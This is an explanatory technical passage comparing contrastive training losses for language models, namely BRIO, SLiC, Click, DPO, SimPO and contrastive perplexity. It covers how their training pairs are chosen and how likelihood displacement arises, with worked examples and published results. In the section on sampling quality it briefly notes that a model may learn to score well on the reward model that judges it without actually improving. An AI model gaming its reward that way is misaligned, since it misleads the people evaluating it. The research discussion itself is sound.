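A contrastive loss on sequence likelihood adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each of two continuations, then compares the totals. Unlikelihood, CRINGE and targeted negative training instead compute a separate penalty at each token. The version in Click comes from research on summarisation, which aimed to make a model give its better summaries higher probabilities than its worse ones.

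### Ranking summaries by likelihood

*BRIO* (Liu et al., 2022) started from BART, a language model already trained with cross-entropy to summarise news. *BRIO* scored several BART summaries of each article with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written reference summary. BART gave the highest-scoring summary a higher probability than the lowest-scoring one only 54.8% of the time, little better than chance. Cross-entropy on the reference summary does not control how the model ranks other summaries.

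The BRIO method ranks the model's own summaries by ROUGE and adds a loss for every pair: max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + margin), where f is the log likelihood of a summary divided by a power of its length. The margin grows with how far apart the two summaries are ranked, so it is three times as large between the first and fourth as between neighbours. After training, the model gave the best summary a higher probability than the worst one 79.6% of the time.

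Liu and colleagues kept cross-entropy on the reference summary as a second term. They got their best results on one news dataset by giving the contrastive loss 100 times the weight of cross-entropy. With the contrastive loss alone, the model could still rank summaries but could no longer write them. The contrastive loss constrains only the likelihood of whole summaries, but a model writes one token at a time and needs a sensible probability at every step.

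Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, introduced a similar method called SLiC. It ranks the model's outputs by their similarity to the reference text, which it measures with the model's internal representations instead of ROUGE. They compared four losses, and the simplest did best:

max(0, margin + log P(worse) − log P(better))

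The loss uses the same margin for every pair and does not correct for length. It improved average ROUGE on four summarisation datasets by 4.3% over ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 3.5% for BRIO's ranking loss. A version whose margin depended on the difference between the two similarity scores improved it by 3.6%. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the order of the candidates matters more than their exact scores.

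SLiC kept about 85% of its improvement without cross-entropy or any other term that held the model close to its starting point. This is hard to reconcile with BRIO's result. The two methods differ in their base models, margins and treatment of length, and neither paper isolates the cause. SLiC's training may have stopped before the individual token probabilities had deteriorated much.

Both methods need a reference text. *BRIDO* (2025) keeps BRIO's loss but ranks summaries by their similarity to one another, aiming to reduce invented content.

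### Click's loss

Open-ended writing has no reference text, so Zheng and colleagues kept SLiC's loss and replaced the similarity ranking with a label function. For the toxicity and sentiment tasks, the model writes 20 continuations of each training prompt. Click then pairs unwanted samples with wanted ones, preferably of similar likelihood. The loss for a pair is:

max(0, γ + log P(unwanted) − log P(wanted))

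where γ is the margin. The full objective is cross-entropy plus α times this loss. The cross-entropy term uses a separate collection of existing wanted text, such as the non-toxic replies in a dialogue dataset. Zheng and colleagues set γ to 20 for toxicity and 15 for sentiment and repetition, and α to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively.

Suppose the unwanted sample has a log likelihood of −30 and the wanted one −33, so the unwanted sample is e³, or about 20, times as likely. With a margin of 20, the loss is 20 − 30 + 33 = 23. It reaches zero only when the wanted sample is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as the unwanted one. If both samples are 20 tokens long, that is an average factor of only about 2.7 per token.

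The model can bring the contrastive loss to zero in several ways. The log likelihood of the unwanted sample could fall to −53, or that of the wanted sample could rise to −10. Both could also fall, to −80 for the unwanted sample and −60 for the wanted one, which would make the wanted sample far less likely. This last outcome is called likelihood displacement, and only the cross-entropy term counteracts it.

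### Contrastive learning of representations

Some methods called "contrastive" change a network's internal representations instead of comparing the probabilities of texts. One is SimCTG, from *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022). Zheng and colleagues compared Click with SimCTG on repetition. A language model represents each token in a passage as a vector, a long list of numbers. The SimCTG paper attributes repetitive text to vectors that are too similar to one another.

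SimCTG adds a term to cross-entropy that pushes the vectors of different tokens apart. A follow-up paper, *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022), measures how similar the vectors are by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens in a passage. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. SimCTG comes with a decoding method, contrastive search, which penalises a candidate token if its vector resembles that of an earlier token.

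This training does not use wanted and unwanted samples, so it cannot target toxicity or negative sentiment. It could reduce repetitive text because token similarity is closely related to repetition.

### Which tokens change?

While the loss for a pair is above zero, each training step raises the log likelihood of the wanted sample and lowers that of the unwanted one with equal strength. As in cross-entropy training, raising the log probability of a token with probability p increases its score by 1 − p and decreases the other scores, and lowering it does the reverse.

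Every token in the unwanted sample gets a downward push of 1 − p, before multiplication by α, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Reversed cross-entropy applies the same push, which can ruin a model's language if nothing limits it. Click limits it with a margin, so a pair stops contributing to the loss once the gap between the two samples' log-likelihoods is wide enough.

The unlikelihood loss pushes a token down with a strength equal to p, the token's probability, so it pushes hardest on common tokens, such as a comma. The contrastive loss pushes hardest on improbable ones, such as a rare insult.

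The wanted sample also affects the push on each word's score. The next table shows the total push for the invented pair "a kind man" and "a stupid man", using the probabilities before training. It compares the contrastive loss with cross-entropy on the wanted sample plus unlikelihood on the unwanted one. All the losses have a weight of 1.

| Word and context | Probability | Contrastive loss | Cross-entropy and unlikelihood |
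|---|---|---|---|
| "a", which begins both samples | 0.40 | 0 | +0.20 |
| "kind" after "a" | 0.05 | +1.00 | +0.95 |
| "stupid" after "a" | 0.04 | −1.00 | −0.08 |
| "man" after "kind" | 0.30 | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| "man" after "stupid" | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.30 |

The contrastive pushes on "a" cancel because the word has the same context in both samples. At the next position, "kind" gets a push of exactly +1, "stupid" gets exactly −1, and no other word gets a push, because the difference between two log probabilities from the same softmax equals the difference between the two words' scores. After that, the contexts differ. "Man" gets an upward push after "kind" and a downward push after "stupid", and these partly cancel because the network uses the same weights in both contexts.

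### Does the model have more freedom?

Zheng and colleagues argue that a loss on whole sequences gives the model more freedom than unlikelihood loss, because the model can focus on the tokens that lead to the unwanted attribute. This is true of the point where the loss reaches zero and training can stop. The unlikelihood loss on "a stupid man" reaches zero only if "a", "stupid" and "man" all have zero probability, whereas the contrastive loss can reach zero if the probability of "stupid" alone falls far enough.

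The gradient pushes hardest on improbable tokens, whether or not they are offensive. If the unwanted sample were "a stupid man from Leeds" and "Leeds" had a probability of 0.001, the push on "Leeds" would be 0.999, about as strong as the push on "stupid". But "Leeds" probably appears about as often in wanted samples as in unwanted ones, so its upward and downward pushes should roughly cancel over many pairs. Insults appear mostly in unwanted samples, so the downward pushes on them accumulate.

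The loss can therefore target the right words only if the two groups of samples differ mainly in the attribute. If a classifier wrongly labels many harmless sentences about a minority group as toxic, the group's name will also appear more often in unwanted samples, and training will make the model less likely to use it.

Cancellation also protects ordinary tokens that appear in both samples, which unlikelihood tends to suppress. If a comma has probability 0.9 in both, the contrastive loss pushes it up by 0.1 in the wanted sample and down by 0.1 in the unwanted one.

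The cancellation is less complete when a shared word is more probable in the wanted sample, as Tuan and Wang show for DPO, whose gradient has the same form. Suppose "man" has a probability of 0.60 after "kind" and 0.30 after "stupid". The upward push is then 0.40 and the downward push 0.70. If the network treats the two contexts alike, "man" becomes less likely in both.

The difference between p and 1 − p also matters for repetition. Once a model is stuck in a loop, it may give the next repeated token a probability of 0.95. Unlikelihood pushes that token down by 0.95, but the contrastive loss by only 0.05. The contrastive loss acts more strongly on the less predictable tokens that start the loop. Judging by the gradients alone, its advantage over unlikelihood should be larger for rare insults than for loops already under way.

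Zheng and colleagues did not test their argument about freedom separately. Their ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, covered the choice and number of pairs, the weight, the margin and a second round of training. None compared a sequence-level loss with a token-level loss on the same pairs.

### Samples of unequal length

Click sums the log probabilities of a sample's tokens without dividing by length. Each token's log probability is normally negative, so a longer sample tends to have a lower sequence likelihood even if its wording is equally natural. If tokens average a log probability of −1.5, a sample at −30 has 20 tokens and a sample at −33 has 22. The initial gap in the worked example could therefore come entirely from two extra tokens.

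Larger differences in length can distort training. Suppose the wanted sample has 10 tokens and a log likelihood of −15, while the unwanted one has 24 tokens and a log likelihood of −36. The wanted sample's log likelihood is already higher by 21, which exceeds the margin of 20, so the model learns nothing from the pair. If the labels were swapped, the loss would be 41, of which 21 would come from length. Training would then have to make the longer text much more probable per token. Pairing samples of similar likelihood reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it if a prompt has few suitable samples.

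A fixed margin also requires a larger difference per token in short texts than in long ones. A margin of 15 requires an average difference of 0.75 per token in a 20-token continuation, but only 0.12 in a 128-token one, the maximum length in Click's repetition test.

Zhao and colleagues had little trouble with unnormalised likelihoods in SLiC. Correcting for length in the search for the most likely summary changed their calibrated models' average quality by only about 0.1 percentage points. But candidate summaries of the same article may be closer in length than free continuations of a prompt, so this is weak evidence that unnormalised likelihoods also cause little trouble in Click.

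### DPO as a smoother comparison

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar loss from reinforcement learning. Under a drift penalty, the best possible model gives a continuation with reward r the probability P = P₀ × exp(r / β) / Z, where P₀ is the continuation's likelihood under the reference model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r = β log(P / P₀) + β log Z, so the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

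DPO then assumes that the probability of a person preferring one continuation to another depends on the difference between their rewards. It converts the difference into a probability with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Z is the same for both continuations and cancels out. This makes the method practical, because computing Z would require a sum over every possible continuation. The resulting loss is:

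−log σ(β × [log(P(wanted) / P₀(wanted)) − log(P(unwanted) / P₀(unwanted))])

To compare DPO with Click, let g be the log likelihood of the wanted sample minus that of the unwanted one, and let g₀ be the same difference under the reference model. The DPO loss is then log(1 + exp(−β × (g − g₀))), while Click's contrastive loss is max(0, γ − g). Both losses fall as g rises, but Click's falls in a straight line and stays at zero once g reaches the margin γ, whereas DPO's flattens gradually.

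The gradients of Click and DPO point in the same direction but have different weights. Click's weight is 1 below the margin and 0 above it. DPO's is σ(−β × (g − g₀)), which starts at 0.5 for every pair, rises if the model shifts toward the unwanted sample, and approaches 0 as it shifts toward the wanted one. The table follows the earlier pair, with γ at 20 and β at 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default. The weights omit the factors α and β.

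| Gap g | Click's loss | Click's weight | DPO's loss | DPO's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, at the start | 23 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

By the time Click stops training on this pair, DPO's weight has fallen by about four fifths, but it never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of DPO without this weight can make a model degenerate. They also tested a baseline called "unlikelihood", but it directly raises the probability of the wanted sample and lowers that of the unwanted one, so its results may not apply to the −log(1 − p) penalty. Click has no gradual weight and relies on its margin and cross-entropy term to prevent similar degeneration.

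### What does the reference model do?

DPO trains on how much the likelihood of each continuation in a pair has changed relative to the reference model. A continuation may be improbable because it is long or contains a rare name, but the reference model will usually give it a low probability for the same reason, and DPO subtracts this shared effect. Click instead applies its margin to the raw likelihoods, so pairs that start with a wide gap in the wrong direction need much more training than others.

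The drawback of this correction is that the model generates text from its own likelihoods, without the reference model. In the worked example, DPO's implied rewards are in the right order as soon as g rises above −3, even though the unwanted sample is still almost 20 times as likely as the wanted one. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports this problem in practice. After DPO training, the wanted response had the higher average log probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

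The reference model also limits how far the new model drifts. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as an implicit KL constraint, and β controls its strength. DPO's weight falls to 0.12 after g rises by 20 if β is 0.1, but after a rise of only 4 if β is 0.5. With a larger β, the pressure to change the model further therefore weakens after a smaller rise in g.

This limit applies only to the difference between the two samples' log likelihoods. If both fall by 30, the DPO loss does not change. DPO also has no term that measures drift on other text.

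Click's cross-entropy term raises the absolute likelihood of wanted text from an existing dataset, so it works against changes that make all text less likely. But it also pulls the model towards writing like that dataset, even if the starting model wrote differently, as happened when GPT-2 was trained on film reviews.

A third option is to penalise differences from the starting model's token probabilities directly. Zhao and colleagues tried this in SLiC, using KL divergence at each token of the reference text. ROUGE improved by 4.09% with KL divergence and 4.06% with cross-entropy, so the choice made little difference in their summarisation tests.

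### SimPO and other losses without a reference model

Running a reference model during training takes time and memory. SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced, removes it and compares average log probabilities per token:

−log σ(β × [log P(wanted) / |wanted| − log P(unwanted) / |unwanted|] − γ)

where |wanted| and |unwanted| are the numbers of tokens in the two samples. The loss combines DPO's smooth curve with length normalisation and a margin. In one experiment, Meng and colleagues set β to 2 and γ to 1.6. The weight on a pair then falls to 0.5 when the average log probabilities differ by 0.8, which means that the tokens of the wanted sample are about 2.2 times as probable on average. For two 20-token samples, this is a total gap of 16, close to Click's margins of 15 and 20. For two 128-token samples it would be 102, because SimPO's margin grows with length.

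Dividing by length made a large difference. Meng and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After SimPO training, a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral won 21.5% of these comparisons, adjusted for answer length. Without length normalisation, the model won 11.9% and produced long, repetitive text. It won 16.8% with normalisation but no margin.

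The same paper measured how strongly average log probability rose with response length, using a rank correlation in which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation. DPO's reference model therefore apparently corrects part of the length bias.

These results suggest that unnormalised likelihood is a weakness in Click, but the version of SimPO without length normalisation, unlike Click, had no cross-entropy term. SLiC-HF, a variant of SLiC that learns from human feedback, is closer to Click. It uses the same contrastive loss, but applies its cross-entropy term to the wanted sample in each pair instead of a separate dataset. Meng and colleagues compared SLiC-HF with DPO and SimPO on four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each cell of the table gives the adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2,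 then accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both as percentages.

| Model | Before training on pairs | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 8.4 / 28.1 | 10.9 / 33.7 | 15.1 / 21.8 | 21.5 / 22.2 |
| Mistral, instruct | 17.1 / 40.5 | 24.1 / 39.7 | 26.8 / 40.3 | 32.1 / 35.3 |
| Llama 3, base | 6.2 / 46.3 | 12.3 / 48.8 | 18.2 / 38.7 | 22.0 / 31.5 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 26.0 / 68.7 | 26.9 / 66.6 | 40.3 / 49.8 | 44.7 / 50.7 |

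SLiC-HF improved chat answers least but preserved mathematical ability best on three of the four models. Its cross-entropy term may explain this, since ORPO, which also has one, preserved more mathematical ability than DPO on the same three models. Other differences between the losses could also contribute. The comparison concerns general chat quality, so it does not show which loss best suppresses a specific fault.

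As Meng and colleagues increased the margin γ in SimPO, the model ranked more unseen pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell. The average log likelihood of the wanted responses also fell.

SimPO has neither a reference model nor a cross-entropy term to limit drift. Meng and colleagues observed only modest drift, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate and varied training data. They acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text got worse. In return, training took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than with a standard DPO implementation.

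Several other losses combine the same parts differently. CPO drops the reference model from DPO and adds cross-entropy on the wanted sample. RRHF applies a loss like Click's to length-normalised likelihoods, but sets the margin to zero and also keeps cross-entropy. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), SimPO has no reference model, like CPO, and uses length normalisation, like ORPO.

DPO is probably still the most common of these losses in 2025 and 2026. Meng and colleagues described it as widely adopted in 2024, and Wehner and Fritz used it in their toxicity experiments in 2025. SimPO is a well-known alternative, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) takes it as a starting point. This judgement is based on published research, and companies do not always disclose how they train their models. Click's combination of a fixed margin on unnormalised likelihoods and cross-entropy on separate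 text seems much less common.

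## How are the pairs chosen, and how much does it matter?

A contrastive loss teaches a model any consistent difference between wanted and unwanted samples, so researchers try to pair texts that differ in little besides the target attribute. Click pairs samples with similar sequence likelihoods, while a later method, contrastive perplexity, pairs texts with similar meanings.

### Click's pairing rule

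Zheng and colleagues build the pairs before training, from text that the model itself writes:

1. The model writes 20 continuations of each training prompt for toxicity and sentiment, or 12 for repetition.
2. The label function marks each continuation as wanted or unwanted.
3. Click ranks the continuations by sequence likelihood.
4. Click pairs each unwanted sample with the most likely wanted sample that ranks below it.

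To save computation, Zheng and colleagues keep at most five pairs per prompt for toxicity and three for repetition. About 5 in 20 replies were toxic, so the limit of five mainly affects prompts that produce more toxic replies than average.

The next table applies the rule to six samples. The ranks and labels follow an example in the Click paper, but the log likelihoods are invented. The loss uses a margin of 20.

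| Rank | Label | Log likelihood | Paired with | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wanted | −24 | | |
| 2 | Unwanted | −27 | Rank 4 | 24 |
| 3 | Unwanted | −29 | Rank 4 | 22 |
| 4 | Wanted | −31 | | |
| 5 | Unwanted | −38 | Rank 6 | 26 |
| 6 | Wanted | −44 | | |

Click does not use the most likely wanted sample, at rank 1. Zheng and colleagues argue that this sample is already more likely than every unwanted one, so widening its lead is unnecessary and might make the model overfit to it. This argument does not fit well with the margin, because rank 1 leads rank 2 by only 3, while the loss requires a lead of 20 from every pair that Click does use.

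Their other argument is about fluency. Sequence likelihood partly reflects how natural and coherent a text is, so the continuation at rank 2 is probably better written than the one at rank 6. A model trained to prefer rank 6 might learn to prefer awkward text. Training would also raise the likelihood of a poor continuation, which conflicts with the cross-entropy term.

Click's formula has no candidates only when all the wanted samples have higher likelihoods than the unwanted one. Click then picks the least likely wanted sample, which is the closest match. If the table had an unwanted seventh sample at −50, Click would pair it with rank 6, for a loss of 14. Zheng and colleagues mistakenly write that Click picks the least likely wanted sample when all the wanted samples have *lower* likelihoods, but in that case their formula picks the most likely one.

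### Other ways of pairing the same samples

Zheng and colleagues compared their rule with three alternatives. "Random" picks any wanted sample for the same prompt, "Lower" picks at random from the wanted samples that are less likely than the unwanted one, and "Lowest" picks the least likely wanted sample. On the repetition task, a higher diversity score means less repetition.

| Task and measure | Click | Random | Lower | Lowest |
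|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: chance of a toxic reply in 25 | 0.084 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.200 |
| Toxicity: output perplexity | 6.48 | 6.48 | 6.87 | 7.37 |
| Positive target, negative prompts: positive continuations | 85.8% | 84.0% | 83.8% | 80.6% |
| Positive target: output perplexity | 57.43 | 82.24 | 73.98 | 109.04 |
| Negative target, positive prompts: negative continuations | 90.6% | 89.7% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
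| Negative target: output perplexity | 51.46 | 75.54 | 61.72 | 79.04 |
| Repetition: diversity score | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

On sentiment, the choice of pairs affected fluency far more than control. The model learned the target sentiment from any of the four sets of pairs, but Click's pairs damaged its fluency much less. With a positive target, Click's rule produced only 5 percentage points more positive continuations than Lowest on negative prompts, and less than 1 point more on neutral prompts, but it nearly halved output perplexity. Its output was slightly less varied, with a Dist-2 of 0.80, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for the alternatives.

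The choice of pairs made less difference to toxicity, unless the pairs were very poor. The chatbot fine-tuned on non-toxic text had a 0.450 chance of at least one toxic reply. Random pairs reduced this to 0.105, and Click's rule reduced it to 0.084. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on labelled pairs rather than from Click's way of choosing them.

Repetition was the most sensitive of the three tasks to how pairs were chosen. One possible reason is that loops are highly predictable, so repetitive samples may be much more likely than most wanted ones. Carelessly chosen pairs would then differ widely in likelihood, and the model could narrow the gap by favouring unusual words without learning to avoid loops. The ablations did not test this explanation.

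The results support the fluency argument better than the overfitting argument. Lowest, which creates the widest gaps, did worst on every measure in the table. If the overfitting argument is right, Lower should beat Random, because Lower leaves out wanted samples that are already ahead. Lower did better than Random on fluency in the sentiment task, but worse on fluency in the toxicity task and on diversity in the repetition task.

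### Contrastive perplexity

Two continuations can be equally likely but have nothing else in common. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) instead pairs clean and toxic versions of the same statement, such as "Let's rethink this plan" and "That's a stupid plan". Klein and Nabi want a model to learn to express an idea politely rather than avoid the subject.

One study started with harmless sentences from SafeNLP, a dataset of statements about 13 social groups. For each sentence, an uncensored version of the open chat model Vicuna-13B generated several ordinary paraphrases and several deliberately toxic ones. The toxic paraphrases are "hard negatives", unwanted samples that closely resemble wanted ones.

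The loss compares perplexities, so it corrects for length. For each sentence, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the trained model's perplexity on each paraphrase.
2. Average the perplexities of the clean paraphrases to get a "prototype", c.
3. Give each paraphrase a similarity of exp(−|φ − c|), where φ is its perplexity. This is 1 at the prototype and approaches 0 far from it.
4. Add up the similarities of the clean paraphrases (C) and of the toxic ones (T). The loss is −log(C / (C + αT)), where α is a weight of 1.0 or 1.1.

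Suppose the clean paraphrases have perplexities of 9, 10 and 11, and two toxic ones have 11 and 12. The prototype is 10, C is 1.74, T is 0.50, and the loss is 0.25 with α at 1. If training moves the toxic paraphrases to 14 and 16, T falls to 0.02 and the loss to 0.01. The published formula also divides every similarity by a temperature, but the temperature cancels out of the fraction. Klein and Nabi tuned it, so their code may use it differently.

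The formula does not require toxic text to become less likely. A toxic paraphrase with a perplexity of 6 is as far from the prototype as one at 14, and the loss would push the one at 6 even lower, making it more likely. The method therefore depends on toxic text starting with a higher perplexity than clean text. This was true of Mistral-7B, one of the models trained, whose perplexity was 3.03 on clean validation text and 5.04 on toxic text. Training raised these figures to 3.59 and 7.94, so clean text also became somewhat less likely.

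#### Results on toxicity

Klein and Nabi gave each model toxic statements to continue and used the HateBERT classifier to count toxic continuations. They also measured how similar in meaning each continuation was to the prompt. A very high similarity suggests that the model is copying the prompt. They associate values of 0.3 or below with text that is unrelated to the prompt or incoherent.

| Model | Toxic, before | Toxic, after | Similarity, before | Similarity, after |
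|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 58.9% | 36.6% | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 76.9% | 11.4% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.1% | 4.3% | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The result for Mistral-7B is the most convincing. Toxicity fell for all 13 groups, perplexity on encyclopedia text rose only from 7.20 to 7.27, and scores on most general benchmarks fell by no more than 2 percentage points. The largest drop was from 71% to 68% on a trivia test. Llama-2-7B had the largest fall in toxicity, but its similarity ended in the range that Klein and Nabi associate with degeneration.

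An instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B improved from 26.9% to 2.8%. Klein and Nabi also used the contrastively trained model to rewrite other models' output. When it rewrote text from the original Mistral-7B, 9.9% of the results were toxic, compared with 24.1% for an instruction-tuned model without the contrastive training.

They also trained Mistral-7B with three other methods. Toxicity was 7.4% with DPO, 13.9% with PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) and 28.3% with SimPO. DPO took 2.3 times as long to train as contrastive perplexity. Toxicity differed by only about 3 percentage points between the two, and DPO's results varied by about as much between training runs.

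#### How many samples does it need?

Contrastive perplexity reduced toxicity much more when each sentence had several clean and several toxic paraphrases. With one of each, 17.2% of Mistral-7B's continuations were toxic, compared with 7.4% for DPO, and the results varied widely between runs. With seven of each, toxicity fell to 4.3%, but similarity also fell, to 0.33. The chosen configuration reached the same toxicity with a similarity of 0.40. The method's lead over DPO may therefore come partly from using more paraphrases in each comparison.

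Klein and Nabi's method needs both clean and toxic paraphrases. When they trained only on clean paraphrases, toxicity nearly doubled, from 33.1% to 65.1%, because the model copied more of its toxic prompts. When they trained only against toxic paraphrases, toxicity fell to zero, but the model produced only strings of single characters.

These experiments show that the whole method works on Mistral-7B. They don't show how much the close match in meaning contributes, because none of them replaced the toxic paraphrases with unrelated toxic sentences.

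### How far apart should the samples be in quality?

Click and contrastive perplexity keep pairs close in likelihood or meaning, but the two samples still need to differ clearly in the attribute. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how large that difference should be in DPO training for general chat quality. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the best, the worst, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

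Training usually worked best when the preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was two below. With these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.2% of the length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.6% when the responses were one and two standard deviations above the mean. Pairing the best response with the worst produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. As they drew more samples, this pairing stopped improving the models and often made them worse. They recommend choosing the preferred response from a large sample but the rejected one from only five responses.

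This is compatible with Click's preference for close pairs, since Click matches pairs by likelihood, while Xiao and colleagues varied quality. But it points to a possible weakness in binary labels, because Click may pair a barely toxic reply with a barely acceptable one, and the model would probably learn little from the comparison.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the preferred responses matter more than the rejected ones. Performance hardly changed when they kept the preferred responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones. Improving the preferred responses helped consistently.

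Their mathematical analysis also helps to explain why pairs should match in everything but the attribute. If the wanted and unwanted samples are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss gives each response a probability proportional to

P₀ × (w / u)^(1/β)

where P₀ is its likelihood under the reference model, and w and u are its probabilities among the wanted and unwanted samples. With β at 0.5, a response that is twice as common among the wanted samples gains a factor of 4 before rescaling. With β at 0.1, it gains a factor of about 1,000. The formula does not depend on why the response is more common. If the wanted samples tend to be awkward, DPO amplifies awkwardness as well as the intended attribute. Click uses a different loss, but its gradient has the same direction for each pair, so a similar effect could explain the high output perplexity of its Lowest pairs.

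*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) provides evidence that the choice of unwanted samples can still matter. In its experiments on programming problems, DPO tended to give worse results when the rejected answers came from sources whose answers were more likely under the reference model. Click's unwanted samples come from the model itself, so they may be more likely than samples from another source. But the unwanted text that a model is likely to write is also what most needs suppressing, so this result may not carry over to toxicity.

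### Sampling quality and coverage

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied the effect of drawing preferred responses from a better source. In a simplified mathematical model, they showed that taking the best of several samples strengthens the gradient when the current model is far from its target. This advantage is less certain when the model is close to the target.

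They then tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and a reward model chose the best response from a pool of these 16 and the original preferred response. After DPO training on the improved data, the new model beat one trained on the original data on 52.7% of prompts. A second round, using responses from the new model, raised this to 58.6%. The same reward model selected the responses and judged the results, so the new model may have learned to score well on it without writing better responses.

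Kim and colleagues checked for this on four standard benchmarks and saw no consistent sign of it. But after the second round, the model scored 68.6% on a test of following instructions, compared with 76.2% for the model trained on the original data, and 77.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 80.5%. The training that raised the reward may therefore have weakened some of the model's other abilities.

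Their analysis also shows that DPO provides no direct signal about responses that never appear in the training pairs. The probabilities of these responses can still change through the network's shared weights, but the loss does not control how.

Pairs are especially hard to form when the fault is rare. If each continuation has a 1% chance of being toxic, 20 samples will include a toxic one for only about 18% of prompts, and Click cannot form a pair for the rest. It also cannot form a pair when every continuation is unwanted, which may happen when a gloomy prompt needs a cheerful continuation. Contrastive perplexity avoids both problems because another model writes the clean and toxic versions on request, though these may differ from what the model being trained would write.

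## Where does the removed probability go?

A model's probabilities always add up to one, so any probability an unwanted text loses goes to other texts. A contrastive loss on sequence likelihood constrains only the gap between the wanted and unwanted samples, so it does not specify which texts should gain probability. That gap can widen while both samples become less likely.

### How both samples can lose probability

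Suppose a model has to answer a question with one word, and the training pair marks "No" as better than "Never". If the model could set each word's score separately, the loss would raise the score of "No", lower that of "Never", and leave the rest unchanged, so the probability of "No" would have to rise. But a network computes all the scores from one internal vector, which summarises the text so far. Each word in the vocabulary has its own vector, and its score is the dot product of the two (the sum of the products of their matching entries). A change to the internal vector therefore changes every score.

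Suppose words differ only along one axis of agreement, with "Yes" at +2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. If "No" is the wanted word and "Never" is the unwanted one, the gradient moves the internal vector in the direction −2 − (−3) = +1, which is towards "Yes". The table shows invented probabilities before and after a move of one unit.

| Word | Position on the axis | Before | Change in score | After |
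|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (wanted) | −2 | 0.70 | −2 | 0.11 |
| "Never" (unwanted) | −3 | 0.20 | −3 | 0.01 |
| "Yes" | +2 | 0.10 | +2 | 0.88 |

The model now answers "Yes" 88% of the time, yet both contrastive losses have improved because "No" has gone from 3.5 to 9.5 times as likely as "Never". Click's loss, with a margin of 15, falls from 13.7 to 12.7, and DPO's, with β at 0.1, falls from 0.69 to 0.64.

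### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They say it occurs when training reduces the loss but also lowers the wanted samples' average log probability. They call it benign if the probability goes to texts as good as the wanted ones, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as texts with the opposite meaning.

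In their simplest experiments, a model had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. They briefly trained three open models on the wanted answers with cross-entropy, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the wanted token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each on a different prompt.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of the wanted token | Tokens that gained |
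|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes" and "Yeah", and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and variants of "Sure" |

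When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went harmlessly to other spellings of the wanted answer. When they had similar meanings, much of it often went to an answer with the opposite meaning. Other researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to interference between many training examples or tokens, or to the cross-entropy stage before DPO. None of these is necessary for displacement, because it also occurred with one prompt, one-token answers and no cross-entropy stage.

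Razin and colleagues trace the effect to similarity between the two samples as the network represents them. For one-token answers, the wanted token tends to lose more when its vector overlaps more with the unwanted token's vector. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction of the wanted vector minus the unwanted one, as "Yes" did above. For longer texts, the internal vectors at each position matter too, and the analysis leads to a similarity score:

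CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the wanted and unwanted samples. CHES stands for "centered hidden embedding similarity", and a higher score predicts more displacement.

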